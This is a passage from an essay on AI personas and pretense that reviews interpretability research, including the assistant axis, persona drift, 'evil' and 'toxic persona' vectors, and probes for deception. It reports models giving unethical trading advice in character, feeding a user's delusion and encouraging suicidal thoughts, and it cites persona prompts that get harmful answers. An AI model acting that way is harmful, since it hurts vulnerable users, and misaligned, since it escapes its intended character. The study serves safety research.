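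Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe several views of what might lie behind that character. They don't discuss quarantine, so the last column below is an inference from each view.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Whose beliefs could a quarantine protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, named after a fictional monster | An alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask | The alien agent's |
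| Actor | Another humanlike persona, which plays the Assistant | The actor's |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between personas | Each persona's own, but none that they all share |
| Narrative | A story that the model is telling, perhaps with an implied author | The author's, if there is one |
| Operating system | A simulation with no goals of its own | The Assistant's, when it plays a further role |

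The "router" in this table chooses which character speaks, and is not the one that Steele and colleagues found.

Text that models write outside their usual conversations provides some evidence about these views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's message, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file instead of writing a poem. Another model, asked to repeat a single word many times, eventually produced text resembling its original training data. If a hidden agent were in charge, we might expect to see some of its goals when the model stops writing as the Assistant, but mostly we see ordinary text prediction.

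Yet the Assistant doesn't disappear completely. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user was about to toss a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would work out a dice probability, and if tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude completed it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while the model before post-training usually gave both outcomes about the same probability.

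An assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands, so this result looks like leakage from a character into the model's account of events. Marks and colleagues call it "persona leakage" when they explain it on the operating system view. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. Or the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is some evidence against the view that a trained model only predicts what a typical text would say next.

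### Playing a role and realising it

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. A system has a quasi-belief if it behaves consistently enough for us to interpret it as believing something. Chalmers identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware.

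He also denies that this entity is playing a part. In a debate quoted in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he writes that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant", and that role-playing and realizing differ even in behaviour and function. We might compare an actor who plays a nurse with a student who trains to be one. The student also learns a role that other people designed, and may begin by copying them. But after training, the student has no second set of beliefs in which they are really something else.

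Jack Lindsey, one of the three who proposed the persona selection model, replied with an example. A model given a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born will write that he was born in 1917. It would be strange to say that the model realises Kennedy. Saying that it realises its own idea of Kennedy sounds a lot like saying that it role-plays him. This is a difficulty for Chalmers because the model writes the Assistant's lines in the same way.

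A shared process doesn't rule out a difference in function, though. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to answering as Gemini. No similar instruction is known to make the model drop the assistant persona and answer as something more basic. This asymmetry supports Chalmers's view that the default persona has a special status, but we would also expect it if the assistant were just the character that training had made most likely.

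*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to have. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the person it was talking to, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like one of degree. The essay concludes that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's beliefs are real. For quarantine, we may not need that decision, because a quasi-belief that guides what a model does outside a game is already something to protect. But the objection shows that quasi-belief needs a stricter test than whether a description fits.

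Others would not credit the model with a persona's mental states. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions. Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states, simulationists that it simulates the persona, and fictionalists that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper defends fictionalism, arguing that realists can't explain how training would produce such mental states and that simulation raises hard conceptual questions. Fictionalism seems right when the persona is Aristotle, but it leaves open whether the model is more like a novelist, who has to keep the story apart from her beliefs, or like the printed novel, which has no beliefs.

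These positions mostly predict the same output from a model, so conversation alone will rarely be enough to decide between them. Dung and Thormann (2026) give the example of a model that describes its supposed stage fright. Saying that the model is only playing a certain kind of person explains little until somebody specifies what evidence would count against that claim. One place to look for evidence is the model's activations, where researchers have found clear signs that models represent the character they are playing.

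### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map the characters available to three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from lawyers and gamers to ghosts and a hive mind. For each role they wrote five system prompts and asked the same 240 questions under each, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't adopt it.

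They averaged a model's activations over its answers in each role. This gave one vector (a list of numbers) per role, or sometimes two if the model played the role fully in some answers and partly in others. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the directions along which these vectors differed most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards, ghosts and tricksters, to characters such as reviewers, analysts and consultants. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the end of this direction. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The largest single difference between the characters these models play is therefore how much they resemble the assistant.

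Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis more directly, as the average activations for the default assistant minus the average for all fully adopted roles. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, they chose 50 roles close to the assistant, prompted the models to play them, and pushed the activations away from the assistant end. Qwen normally combined such a role with its usual identity. For example, when it was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After a moderate push, it said it was born in São Paulo. When it was pushed while playing a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or poetic speech.

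The axis doesn't come entirely from training the model to be an assistant. The researchers applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama without this training and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". When the researchers pushed these models towards the assistant end, they more often described helpful professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often described a religious purpose. The assistant seems to draw on human characters that the model had learned before this training, as Marks and colleagues would expect.

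### Drifting out of character

A model can also move along the axis without being asked to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other models pose as users and hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

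The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. So the model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position.

A model can also move back toward the assistant during a conversation. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to be an information broker who helps people trade on inside information. It began far from the assistant and gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen moved back into its usual range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had answered all the earlier harmful questions.

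Human games of pretend don't work quite like this. Nichols and Stich's players start from a premise that somebody has chosen and stop when they want to do something else, whereas Qwen began to leave its role because it was asked the kind of questions an assistant usually answers. Drift is even less like pretending. Nobody proposes a game, so the user has no game to end, and we have no reason to think that the model has distinguished what it says from what it represents as true.

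Drift can also do harm. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced they were discovering a new theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama stayed in the part of a devoted companion and encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. An actor playing that part would step out of it if the other person were really in danger, because the actor's beliefs about the real situation still guide what they do.

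The researchers reduced such behaviour by stopping the models from moving too far along the axis. At certain layers, they changed the activations *h* according to this rule:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has a length of 1, the limit is 10 and the current position is 7. The difference is −3, so the rule adds three units of *v* and moves the model back to 10. If the position is above 10, the rule changes nothing. Without the rule, prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers report using the rule on two models, Qwen and Llama, where it cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths and other abilities.

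The axis leaves out a lot about a character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Lu and colleagues also warn that a single direction probably can't capture everything about the assistant. They note that they used simulated users, and that none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

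### Villains in books and villains in conversation

In 2025, Chen and others identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing the activations along one of these directions produces the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the prompt and further training can also move a model along these directions. The "evil" vector breaks down into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active when the model reads ordinary texts about these subjects.

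Wang and others at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o the same year. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning made the model misaligned. The one that most strongly controlled its behaviour was a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. In the model's original training data, the feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

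GPT-4o used the same feature when it read a villain's lines and when it behaved like a villain. That fits Nichols and Stich's claim that pretend content and belief share a code. It also fits the persona selection model, since training on bad examples seems to have moved GPT-4o towards a type of character it already represented. But it makes the feature a poor sign of pretense. A quotation in a novel is framed as someone else's speech, which the text doesn't endorse. The feature was also active in the misaligned model, which had no such frame.

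Something similar is true of deception. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a small Llama model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact checker. The main direction along which the characters' activations differed neatly separated the two groups, and the default assistant was close to the honest group. This direction also helped somewhat to detect deception in five sets of examples that were not used to find the direction.

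The direction picks out deceptive characters, but in the experiment the model played deceptive characters only when the researchers told it to. The direction therefore can't show whether the model was deceiving anyone or only playing a deceiver. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters they found reflect distinct persona states in the model or result from how they built the direction.

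### Knowing who is speaking and knowing that it is pretense

All these experiments show that models represent which character is speaking, or what that character is like. Representing that the character is pretended requires more than this. If a novel has one girl who is a queen and another who pretends to be a queen, a reader can recognise both as fictional and notice that they talk the same way without knowing that only the second girl is pretending. Similarly, a language model could represent Aristotle's voice, period and opinions in detail without representing that it is only playing Aristotle.

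The features for fictional content that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't show whether there is a pretender behind the model's characters either, because they may represent only that a situation is unreal. A person can know that a play is fiction without being in it, but an actor also has to know that the lines are not their own opinions.

Some of Lu and colleagues' results come closer to suggesting a pretender. A model that says it is a language model and can also offer legal advice seems to keep track of both itself and its role. After a push along the axis, it claims to be a person with a birthplace. We could say that the model knew it was playing a role and then forgot, or the push may simply have replaced an AI that offers legal advice with a human lawyer, who has no reason to mention language models. The second explanation doesn't require the first character to have represented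 anything as pretended.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to keep the character the same and change only whether it is pretended. Smith and colleagues describe a similar problem with animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Changing what the owner believes might show which, but watching the dog whine again won't. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned a habit.

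To look for a representation of pretense, researchers could have a model read the same Earth-centred speech from an astronomer who believes it, an actor playing the astronomer, and a fraud who disbelieves it but wants the audience to accept it so that he can sell horoscopes. A persona representation might be nearly the same in all three settings, but a representation of pretense should distinguish the actor from both the astronomer and the fraud. If researchers found such a difference, they could test it on doctors and pirates, since a representation that worked only for astronomers would probably be tracking something about astronomy.

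Showing that a model tracks its own pretending is harder than showing that it tracks other people's. Steele and colleagues found routers that separate what Alice believes from what is real, but Alice is someone the model reads about. Researchers could train a router on stories about people who pretend, then test it while the model itself plays a part. If the router also worked there, the model would be using the same information about its own role as about theirs. This would be some evidence for the kind of structure Leslie described, in which the child represents both her mother's pretending and her own.

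Researchers would still need to show that the model uses the information. Suppose they removed it while the model was playing a baker who swears by 450 °F. If the information marked pretense, the model should still sound like the baker and give the baker's opinions, but it should become more likely to set a real oven to 450 °F, or to say after the game that it had meant what it said. If the model stopped sounding like the baker, the researchers would have removed the persona instead of a marker of pretense.

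Lu and colleagues' answers are an easy place to start because the researchers already sorted them by whether the model fully adopted a role or still identified as an AI. Comparing the two kinds of answer for the same role would keep the character roughly constant. The comparison might only detect the words "as an AI", so it would need to leave out the parts of each answer where the model describes itself. Even then, a model that never mentions being an AI could still be pretending, just as a good actor playing Hamlet doesn't tell the audience that he is someone else.

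### Can facts be safe if nobody is pretending?

A model might not need a pretender to keep its facts apart from its roles. Nichols and Stich thought that a young child could pretend without thinking about pretending, as long as pretend content stayed out of the belief box. Perhaps a model has a store of facts that every persona can draw on and that stays the same whatever a persona says, even if nothing in the model represents the persona as fictional.

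Marks and colleagues seem to assume that a model has a store of knowledge separate from what its characters say. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may not know the boiling point. This distinction makes sense only if what the author knows is separate from what the character says. Marks and colleagues apply the same distinction to models, and attribute some of the Assistant's odd mistakes to the model's own ignorance or limited ability.

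One of their examples shows how a model could hide a fact without anyone lying or pretending. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could use Alice for most questions and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely doesn't know what happened, but the facts are still in the weights, and Alice can use them in the next answer.

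In ordinary use, much of the protection of a model's stored knowledge from pretend content is automatic, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Von Klinski and colleagues could also still use probes to identify the truth in short exchanges while a model spoke in character. Neither fact requires a pretender behind the characters. Fine-tuning, however, can change the stored knowledge that any persona draws on.

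But a store of facts helps little if the current character doesn't use it. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation about machine consciousness with their limit in place, Qwen answered the same user messages with appropriate caution and no longer encouraged the delusion. Its weights were the same in both versions, so the drifted character also had the information it needed for a sensible reply but didn't use it.

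People who pretend have this problem less, because their beliefs still affect what they do during the game, as when a child stops short of eating a mud pie. A model with no self behind its characters could do the same if something made it check the facts before it acted, whichever character was speaking.

That check matters more when a model can act as well as talk. Shanahan and colleagues, who deny that there is anyone behind the role, accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one begins to look moot once a model can send email. Someone who acts on a false message from a model's character is no better off because the model was only playing. A model that stayed in character while it talked, but relied on the real facts when it used tools with real effects, would be doing what the child does with the mud pie.
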